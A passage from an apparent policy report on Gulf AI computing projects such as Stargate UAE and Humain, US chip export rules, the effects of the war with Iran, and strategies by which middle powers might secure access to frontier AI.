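According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The campus would provide computing to US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and to other cloud providers that the governments approved. The UAE promised to stop anyone from diverting the technology, and both governments would tighten the checks on customers. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of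 the UAE, close enough to get fast service from the campus.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost about $30 billion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the first 200 MW would open in 2026, and the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Abu Dhabi's media office, quoted in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*, said G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems and Cisco would provide network security.

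In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said in 2025 that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, so building 5 GW in Abu Dhabi would oblige it to support at least another 5 GW in the United States. OpenAI also cites an earlier Emirati promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. This promise is better understood as an ambition than an obligation, because the sum is more than twice what the UAE's economy produces in a year.

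### The export licences

The chips needed American permission. In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the exports but suggests making the requirements public, so that other countries know what they would have to do.

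The approval was small compared with the plans. By Humain's figures, 6,000 chips of the same generation use about 14 MW. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 82 MW, less than half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage.

In July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE. Under a rule published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

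- agencies of the UAE government, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, including state-owned companies. The buyer, the final recipient and every end user must all be on the list. Other companies can apply to join, and the secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

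The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends it, and by then the two companies must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. The rule does not define this, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The phrase could mean anything from registering in Delaware to selling control to Americans. G42 has considered selling some shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

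Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment as the UAE, so the Saudi AI company Humain still depends on export licences. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington eases controls for other Gulf partners.

### Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia

Humain is the Saudi state's AI company. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51 per cent of it, and the state oil company Aramco recently acquired the other 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain aims to have 3 GW of data centres by 2030. As in the UAE, the chip deals came with promises to invest in the United States. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion across many industries in May 2025.

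Humain's chip targets have changed several times, and EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists the main ones. In May 2025 the company planned up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. In November it announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States. xAI was to be the first customer of a roughly 500 MW site, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*.

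The plan that Humain announced in October 2026 is much smaller, at 84 MW and about 27,000 chips. That is less than 5 per cent of the earlier target of 600,000, and Humain has not said whether these chips count towards it. About 6,000 are Blackwell chips, which Humain planned to start installing in the last quarter of 2026. The other 21,000 are from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and would follow in mid-2027 if the parties reach final agreements. Most of the capacity, 50 MW, would go to an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

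In November, Humain borrowed up to $667 million from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million is for chips that use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. The grid equipment could therefore supply 40 times the power these chips use. Building the grid first is sensible because power lines last for decades and newer chips appear every year, but it also means that a headline about a 1 GW project may refer only to the electricity supply, not to installed computing.

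### What is running in December 2026

Some of Stargate UAE's buildings are finished, but OpenAI and Oracle have yet to bring it into service. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* gave an earlier target of 200 MW online in the third quarter of 2026. By June the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the first two buildings were complete. They are now entering commissioning, in which engineers test the systems before regular use, and crews are preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

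The delay is modest. G42 finished the buildings less than 19 months after a public announcement, despite a war during that period. But their 200 MW is only 4 per cent of the planned campus's capacity.

| Project | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | Buildings for the first 200 MW finished, commissioning under way |
| Humain at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | Construction of the first 100 MW began by September |
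| Humain in Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Seeking a builder in October, at an estimated $1 billion |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | First 14 MW due to start in the last quarter |
| Humain and AMD | Up to $10 billion of infrastructure in Saudi Arabia and the United States | Some systems in use since August |

MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) are the sources for the two Saudi construction projects, and TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse* is the source for the AMD budget. The number of chips delivered is harder to establish, because the American approvals set only a maximum. The clearest evidence of working chips is in TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, which reports that Humain was serving customers with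 AMD's MI355X processors by the end of August.

### Who controls Stargate UAE

The site is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. The Emirati state controls the roads, the border and the electricity grid, whoever owns the land.

G42 pays for the Stargate UAE buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, and its subsidiary Khazna constructs them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A dispute with G42 over the buildings would therefore be hard to separate from a dispute with the UAE government.

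Nvidia supplies the chips, but the partners did not say in their 2025 announcements who would own them. G42 has approval to buy 35,000, which suggests that it will own some. Since July, OpenAI and Oracle have been able to bring in their own chips without a licence.

**The operation.** OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster, so their engineers decide which programs it runs and who can log in.

Emirati law governs the buildings, staff and power supply, but American export law still applies to the chips. Even moving them to another user inside the UAE can require American permission. OpenAI and Oracle must also obey American orders wherever they operate. The US government showed that it is willing to give such orders in June 2026, when its order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

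The chips running a model must hold its weights in memory, so if OpenAI runs a model in Abu Dhabi, there is a working copy of it there. OpenAI can encrypt the stored copy and keep the keys in the United States, but it is harder to protect weights in use from somebody with physical access to the machines. It could also run smaller models in Abu Dhabi and keep its strongest ones in the United States.

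Each party could therefore hurt the others in a different way.

| Party | What it could do in a quarrel | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government | Cut the power, close the site or seize it | Future American chips, access to American models, and military ties |
| G42 | Lock out the operators or refuse to build more | Rent, and its exemption from licences |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Stop the service and erase the weights | The capacity and their customers in the region |
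| US government | Withdraw approvals and order the operators to stop | American companies' revenue, and other partners' trust |

In an ordinary dispute about prices or data, none of them would want to go this far. A seizure would be more tempting if the UAE expected to lose access anyway. The operators could probably erase the weights first, but the chips would remain. If each chip needs as much power as in Humain's Blackwell systems, 200 MW is enough for about 86,000 chips. Each would be at least twice as fast as an H100, and together they would have more than twice the combined AI computing power of the six G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. The UAE could use them to run open-weight models or train its own.

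Without spare parts and new generations of chips, the site would fall behind within a few years. This gives a government that expects a slow takeoff a strong reason to keep the agreement. The reason would be weaker if takeoff lasted only months, because a few years of computing might then be enough.

The UAE has access to OpenAI's models but does not help develop them. Its access is more secure than an ordinary customer's, though, because OpenAI would lose a very expensive data centre if the relationship broke down.

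### The case for building in the Gulf

The Middle East Institute argues that the United States and China are in a "compute marathon" that the side with the most computing power will win, and that the United States needs sites abroad to outscale China. The UAE is well suited to host such sites, since it ranked first for both speed and returns in *The Compute Coalition*.

A data centre in Abu Dhabi adds to American companies' total computing capacity if they have chips but lack the electricity and planning permission to use them at home. If they are short of chips, every chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for Texas. The July rule is meant to work "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it sets no limit on how many chips the exempt companies can send.

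Electricity is limited in the Gulf too. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The government would have to build power stations as well as data centres, although it can probably do so faster than most democracies.

Gulf capital makes it easier to expand computing capacity. G42 pays for the buildings, which lets its partners spend more on chips and research, and Emirati investment in American data centres adds capacity under American law. But Gulf money is not essential to the expansion, because the largest US technology companies already spend heavily on computing.

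The geopolitical argument for selling American chips to the Gulf states is that they would otherwise buy Chinese ones. Once their engineers have built systems on Nvidia's hardware and software, changing suppliers is expensive, so an early deal could keep these countries aligned with the United States for a long time. The UAE has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China as part of its deal. The argument is weaker if China can spare few advanced chips for export, because the Gulf states then had no good alternative and Washington could have asked for more.

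In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the administration significantly relaxed its controls in the July rule and that it is unclear what the United States got in return. Two of them also wrote *The Compute Coalition*, so they are aware of the economic attractions.

The US government's answer is mainly about defence. The rule cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its status as a major defence partner and its investments in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chips as a reward for that help, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. These benefits are real, but a reward for past help gives Washington less influence over future behaviour than a licence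 it has to renew. Washington has kept some influence over G42, whose exemption lapses in April 2027, but much less over the Emirati government, whose exemption has no expiry date.

### Objections to the deals

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies that tolerate little dissent, and advanced AI could help them watch and control their populations. Supporters reply that American operators would run the largest sites and could refuse such work, whereas a Chinese supplier probably wouldn't. This reply is reasonable for Stargate UAE but weaker for the chips that Emirati ministries and the armed forces can now import without a licence, since no American company has to operate them. A coalition that exists to keep AI in democratic hands would have to explain this exemption.

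Critics also fear that the chips could end up helping China. Smuggling is the easier problem to solve, because a rack of these systems weighs more than a tonne and inspectors can visit a known building and count the racks. The Commerce Department already has an export control officer in the UAE. Spreading the campus over many sites would make counting harder, but still possible.

Renting is harder to police because the customer uses chips over the internet and never takes delivery of them. Critics worry that Beijing could rent G42's computing, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). A Chinese firm could conceal its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere. The two governments promised in 2025 to strengthen checks on customers, and the July rule keeps earlier bans on dangerous uses. Core42's chief executive, Talal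 Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). Outsiders could judge who is right if the security requirements were published.

Theft of model weights would be worse than theft of chips, because a thief could copy the weights any number of times. The person who controls the site's landlord also oversees the UAE's national security, so OpenAI has to consider the risk of theft by the host government as well as by outside hackers. Encryption, American staff and inspections reduce the risk. Keeping the most valuable models out of Abu Dhabi would reduce it further, but the UAE would then have paid for a site that can't run them.

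Some objections concern American politics more than the Gulf. Under the July rule, the US government promises to "favorably review" chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX used a digital currency issued by a company with ties to the Trump family for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on the commerce secretary to testify. MGX still needs a licence for each export, and the two transactions may be unrelated. But the next administration could more easily cancel an agreement that the public suspects of serving the president's family, which would also hurt the UAE.

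The last objection is that the United States can't send its own police to protect data centres on foreign soil, or pass a law to keep their power on, when they matter most. Supporters can fairly reply that the United States still hosts most of the world's high-performance AI computing, so losing the Abu Dhabi campus would not end its lead. That reply weakens as the campus grows. The war with Iran has also shown that data centres can be at risk even when the host country is friendly.

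### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel began their air war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, Reuters reported. The company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the site confirmed that it was near an air base that Iran had also targeted.

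Emirati officials have been rethinking the campus since then. Six people told Reuters about the review, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one ten-square-mile site. The first phase would stay where it is, with more protection. For the rest, officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling. The most sensitive data might go inside mountains in the north and north-east. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

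Spreading out the data centres makes each attack less damaging, but it also makes them less suitable for very large training runs, which work best on chips that are close together. Serving customers works well from many places, so a dispersed campus would be more useful for running models than for training them. Guards and inspectors would also have more buildings to watch.

Investors used to treat the Gulf as safe, but the war has made that much harder. Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for the Gulf states and said each would look for ways to reassure its partners and investors. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover, get a government guarantee or accept the risk. A state-backed company like G42 can absorb a loss that might ruin a private developer.

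The region is still attracting customers. In October, Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, became the first customer of Humain's campus at Neom, the development zone that includes Oxagon, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). But Gulf governments and their companies still fund much of the construction, so continued building is weak evidence that private investors consider the risk acceptable.

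### Gulf computing for Europe

The war has also given the Gulf states a reason to look for partners in Europe. Jesse Marks argues for such a partnership in *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (Arab Gulf States Institute, October 2026). European AI companies would rent computing capacity in the Gulf, and Gulf funds would invest in data centres and AI companies in Europe.

The Gulf states and Europe each have something the other lacks. The Gulf states need customers to make their data centres profitable, but American restrictions limit whom they can serve. European developers already use American technology and raise fewer security concerns than Chinese ones. They also want more computing power and alternatives to the American cloud companies. The European Commission hopes to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Sites in Europe would keep earning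 money for Gulf investors if attacks shut down their sites at home.

Renting data centre capacity in the Gulf would help Europeans in a dispute with an American cloud company, but much less in a dispute with the American government, because the chips are still American. A European firm that wanted to install its own chips in the UAE would need a licence unless Washington added the firm to the exempt list. It could rent from G42 instead, but G42's own exemption may end in April 2027. The firm would also depend on two foreign governments instead of one foreign supplier, and the data centres would be in a region that Iran has recently attacked. Those risks may be acceptable for research or for extra capacity at busy times, but not for the computers that a European hospital or ministry needs in a crisis.

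Gulf investment in Europe avoids most of these problems, and it has already begun. In June, France's public investment bank Bpifrance, the French developer Mistral and MGX announced plans to expand their joint data-centre project to up to 3 GW across France, with priority access for Mistral. In September, the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany, including plans for about 1 GW of data centres. If such a partnership broke up, the data centres would still be in Europe and under European law. MGX could sell its share or refuse to finance the next site, but it could not shut down existing sites from Abu Dhabi without the help of the people running them.

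## Influence without a joint laboratory

The Gulf states have tied themselves to American AI without owning any of the models. Many analysts think other middle powers should also rely on foreign models and bargain for better terms, instead of spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a laboratory that might never catch up. They argue that most of the benefit of AI comes from using it, that models close to the frontier are cheap, and that the United States still needs things only its allies sell. A government can also adjust such a policy if AI develops in a way it didn't expect, whereas it couldn't recover most of the money spent on a failed laboratory.

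### Carnegie's four scenarios

How well this works depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues, the three Carnegie Endowment researchers who also wrote *The Compute Coalition*, sort the possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, which is how much better the best systems are than cheap ones.

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
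|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

Chokepoint World is the future that people who expect AGI soon have in mind. One company or a small group builds systems that are hard to copy, because performance depends on huge amounts of compute and the companies have learned to block distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States stays ahead in chips, partly through export controls, its models pull away from China's, and American companies and their government win. As the models gain cyber and military abilities, security agencies press to limit who can use them. Allied agencies might get restricted access, but the public would get little. The best strategy for some countries is to make the United States depend on them, through the supply chain or in some other way, so that it is reluctant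 to cut them off.

Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of this world in the June 2026 suspension. The suspension came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it was extending access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The US government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

The other three worlds follow from changing one or both variables. If progress is just as fast but cheap models keep up, Washington has little to withhold. In this world, called Transform or Die, the danger for a country is that its firms and ministries change too slowly to compete with others that have the same tools. Whoever reorganises fastest wins, so the right strategy is rapid reform at home.

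In Tiered Access, progress is slow and the premium is large. Countries on good terms with the supplier do best, but the others have years to negotiate long contracts or develop substitutes. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and good models are cheap everywhere. The gains go to countries with capable firms, skilled workers and useful data. A frontier laboratory would be poor value here, since its model would be little better than one that anybody could download.

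Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the variables are not fully independent, because heavy spending on compute could both speed up progress and favour the leader. Present conditions are also hard to place in the grid. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind, which would mean a small premium if AI were improving slowly but a larger one if it were improving quickly.

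### Why a chokepoint is useful in most futures

Winter-Levy and colleagues rate control of a supply-chain chokepoint as valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers. When the premium on frontier models is large, the supplier can bargain for access to them. When it is small, the supplier has less need to bargain and can still export profitably, because developers of cheap models need chips too. A frontier laboratory is worthwhile mainly when the premium is large, and only if the laboratory succeeds.

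They also warn against waiting until the future is clear. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and so would China if it had not built infrastructure for electric vehicles in the 2010s. However, both examples are bets that worked, and Taiwan's took decades to give it its current position.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialisation as one of four routes to more control over AI. A country with existing industrial strengths would concentrate its resources on becoming indispensable in one segment, such as advanced components or specialised chip fabrication. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* takes a broader view of bottlenecks, including any sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects. For example, an AI-designed drug still has to go through clinical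 trials and be manufactured. This broader view gives more countries a chance of influence, although few control such a step as completely as ASML does.

Chokepoints take effect slowly, whereas Washington's order in June took effect almost at once. If the Netherlands stopped selling ASML's machines to chipmakers that serve American companies, the machines already installed would keep working for some time, and the chips in American data centres would keep running. The damage would build up over years, but ASML would lose sales immediately. Suppliers also don't have complete control over what they sell. American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, which weakens an ally's threat to sell it to China instead.

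Brookings advises middle powers to avoid threats altogether. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply American companies with lithography systems, optics, wafers and advanced memory, and depend on American processors and models. Brookings argues that using these supplies to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid, whereas visible mutual dependence gives both sides a reason for restraint. This is sensible diplomacy, but it still relies on Washington believing that the suppliers could stop selling.

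### Putting adoption first

A country can also focus on using AI better than others do. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. These countries have working industries and bureaucracies to transform, and don't have to spend money on a race they would not win. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published the paper, warns them in its summary against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives".

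RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, makes a similar case. For manufacturing, health care or shipping, it argues, a model near the front of the pack is good enough if organisations build it into their daily work. It proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada, which like-minded countries in Europe and Asia could join later, with five parts:

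- a jointly funded programme for defence AI that has to deliver usable systems, not studies
- shared public purchasing, standards and certification
- joint testing of models, drawing on Britain's AI Security Institute
- military test sites and war games
- a visa and exchange scheme for specialists, with higher pay for those who join the Canadian government

Shared certification is probably the most useful of these for the economy. A firm that passed one set of tests could sell in both countries, and the larger market would give its founders a reason not to move to San Francisco. The military parts fit the argument less well. RUSI accepts that in certain military uses a model may have to be faster than the enemy's, if only by milliseconds, so a "good enough" model is a greater risk for an air force than for a shipyard.

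Adoption also increases dependence. A hospital that has reorganised its work around a foreign model has more to lose from a suspension than one that never adopted it. Leicht and Ball treat it as an open question which contracts, technical measures and institutions could durably guarantee access. Part of an answer is to keep an open-weight model ready and write software that can switch to it, so that a suspension would leave the hospital with a weaker model instead of none.

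### Concentrating on critical and regulated uses

Brookings would limit the effort to fields where buyers care who runs the system. An American or Chinese company can usually offer a better or cheaper general-purpose model than a middle power can. But the operator of an electricity grid, railway or hospital network also has to satisfy regulators, insurers and security services, some of whom may reject a Chinese controller at any price. There, a supplier governed by a friendly country's laws has an advantage, and much of the product's value comes from reliability, integration and operating data.

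Brookings sees the greatest opportunity in AI that controls machines, because American companies are less dominant there. But China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, 4.5 times as many as Japan. Competing with it on price or volume would fail, so the critical uses are meant to be a market where price doesn't decide what buyers choose.

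Japan has started with Noetra, a project to build models for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations. The partners can use federated training, in which each plant trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only what the model has learned. Competing manufacturers can then improve the same model without showing one another their data. South Korea would contribute memory chips and its own models, and Europe would contribute a large market and industrial customers. The governments would promise to buy from one another's suppliers, so new firms would have customers and could borrow against future orders.

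This policy would not make them independent. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Washington could block their export. Brookings also estimates that a credible programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. That is roughly as much as Leicht's joint laboratory, and far more than the tens of billions that governments can now plausibly raise. Brookings would still have the partners build some models together by sharing some major training runs. The main difference from a frontier laboratory is that these models could be useful without beating the best American ones.

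Washington might object anyway. According to a Reuters report that Brookings cites, the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an AI organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a partnership of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

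### Buying shares in the leading companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under national regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments all over the world. Foreigners could then own part of a frontier AI company without helping to build its systems. This is roughly how things already work, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Bostrom doesn't hold the idea with great conviction, but thinks it is practical enough to compare with more ambitious plans.

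The fullest version has a single American company. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could each buy shares in it, perhaps up to 20 per cent. The US government would regulate the company and could stop it from releasing or even developing a dangerous model. The government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company might also put many of its data centres abroad to make it harder to seize.

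There would probably be several classes of shares. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn the same profit, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties.

The effect on control can be large. Suppose that out of every 100 shares, 90 are class A, nine are class B and one is class C, carrying 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes. A foreign fund with 20 of the class A shares would receive 20 per cent of the distributed profits but only 1.7 per cent of the votes (20/1,180). The holder of the single class C share would have 85 per cent. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, so the actual numbers would matter a great deal to anyone buying in.

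A foreign shareholder would therefore get dividends, a vote, and possibly the right to sue if the company had a legal duty to benefit the public and neglected it. It would not hold the weights or set the safety rules, and it could not order the company to serve the shareholder's country. This makes shares more useful as insurance than as a means of control. If AI moves income from workers at home to investors in the United States, a government with a large holding could use the dividends to support people who lost their jobs.

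Bostrom's main argument is that property rights are older and better tested than any institution people might invent for AGI. Wealthy and powerful investors in many countries would have a personal interest in defending those rights. Ownership would also be less unequal than under an American government project. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. But votes could be far more concentrated than ownership if the company used share classes like those in the illustration.

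Of the objections the paper discusses, the most serious for middle powers is that the US government could ban exports of the best models, so that shareholders earned money from a technology they weren't allowed to use. China would probably continue its own programme for this reason, even if it owned a large stake. Bostrom replies that rivals would have stronger reasons to race against a nationalised project, in which they had no stake. That is a fair argument for shares over nationalisation, but shareholders could still be denied access to the models.

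The US government could also limit the shareholders' rights. It already reviews foreign investment in defence companies, and can block a purchase, cap the foreign stake or restrict investors' votes and access to information. A company with enormous profits and few employees would also be tempting to seize, and a later government might break its predecessor's promise. Finally, a fast takeoff would leave urgent decisions to a handful of executives and officials. Bostrom suggests very close contact between the company and its government in that case, which would leave foreign shareholders with even less influence over those decisions.

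### Influence through rules

Governments can also try to set conditions on models they neither build nor own. In September 2026 the President of Finland and other leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore a new institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI passed agreed levels of ability.

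The first list had 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it had grown to 21 countries a day later. The list included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France, Japan and India were not on it, and neither were the United States and China, the two governments with authority over the leading developers.

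The signatories still have some influence over American companies because those companies want to sell in their markets. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". A regulator can keep an unsafe product out of its country but can't inspect a model that a company uses only inside its laboratory. A ban also hurts the country's citizens if the banned model is much better than the alternatives.

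Some developers have since agreed to part of what the leaders asked for. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed a follow-up on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but Google was not on the initial list. They promised to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format, and accept independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities. These commitments are useful because outsiders could compare models and notice if a company stopped reporting. But like the September call, the declaration gives foreign governments no right to use a model or stop its development.

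### Whether Britain can organise the middle powers

Britain did not sign the September call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part.

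Britain has a respected testing institute and experience of hosting AI summits. Google DeepMind is based in London, though an American company owns it. The G20 is a good place to approach the United States and China because both are members, but it is less suited to organising a group that wants more independence from them. Britain would also have to persuade the other middle powers that it would side with them in a dispute with the United States, on which it depends heavily for defence and technology.

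British analysts disagree less about the goal than one might expect. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, British Progress argues that the government should use its talent, safety expertise and diplomatic weight as leverage, so that keeping Britain supplied with AI suits both Washington and the companies. It also wants Britain to be able to cope if access ends. A country can pursue both aims alone, and one that had secured good terms for itself would have less reason to take risks for its neighbours.

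GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, claimed in July that these countries have no coherent basis for alignment. His government would gain from dealing with them one at a time, but the problem he raises is real. Dutch, Korean and Emirati interests in AI differ, and a threat to withhold chipmaking tools or memory is much weaker if it comes from only one supplier. A joint laboratory would face the same difficulty with much more money at stake.

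### The case for a laboratory when leverage fails

Supporters of a joint laboratory think a country that follows any of these strategies is still a customer. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, gives an example of what that could mean: a dominant power might demand land or a military base, and a country without economic leverage could do very little about it. Leicht favoured bottlenecks in 2025 and adoption in February 2026, but after the June suspension worked out what a serious joint laboratory would cost.

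A Forethought newsletter that favours using allied leverage advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. It acknowledges that securing this access is the hard part. Allies would have to provide much of their help before they knew whether Washington would keep its side of the bargain.

Countries could also lose their leverage. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most of the difficult steps in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Such a leader might design substitutes for the parts it now imports. It would still have to build factories to make them, so a supplier of complex machinery would probably keep its leverage longer than a country that offered research talent or testing expertise. A country that relied on shares would have influence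 only as long as the host government respected them.

Caffarra (2026), an economist, raises a different objection to the strategy in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Leicht now sees promise in combining Europe's industrial data and skills with American frontier models, but Caffarra thinks this would let American companies capture European industry as well. The risk depends on whether contracts let manufacturers keep their data and change models. A manufacturer that hands over both its data and its processes may turn its supplier into a competitor. Caffarra also mocks the belief that all value depends on frontier models, so the criticism applies to building a $500 billion laboratory as much as to negotiating access.

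The June suspension affected Americans too, because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and suspended the two models for everyone, Brookings reports. Better identity checks would make another suspension easier for Washington, since Americans could keep their access. But allies would still need leverage even with a joint laboratory, because Leicht's plan depends on American chips.

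## Can a coalition afford to reach the frontier?

A joint laboratory would spare its members from bargaining over access only if its models could compete with the best American ones. A coalition that includes the United States already has frontier models, because American companies build them. For a coalition without the United States, chips and money are the obvious obstacles and the easiest to measure.

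### Where the chips are

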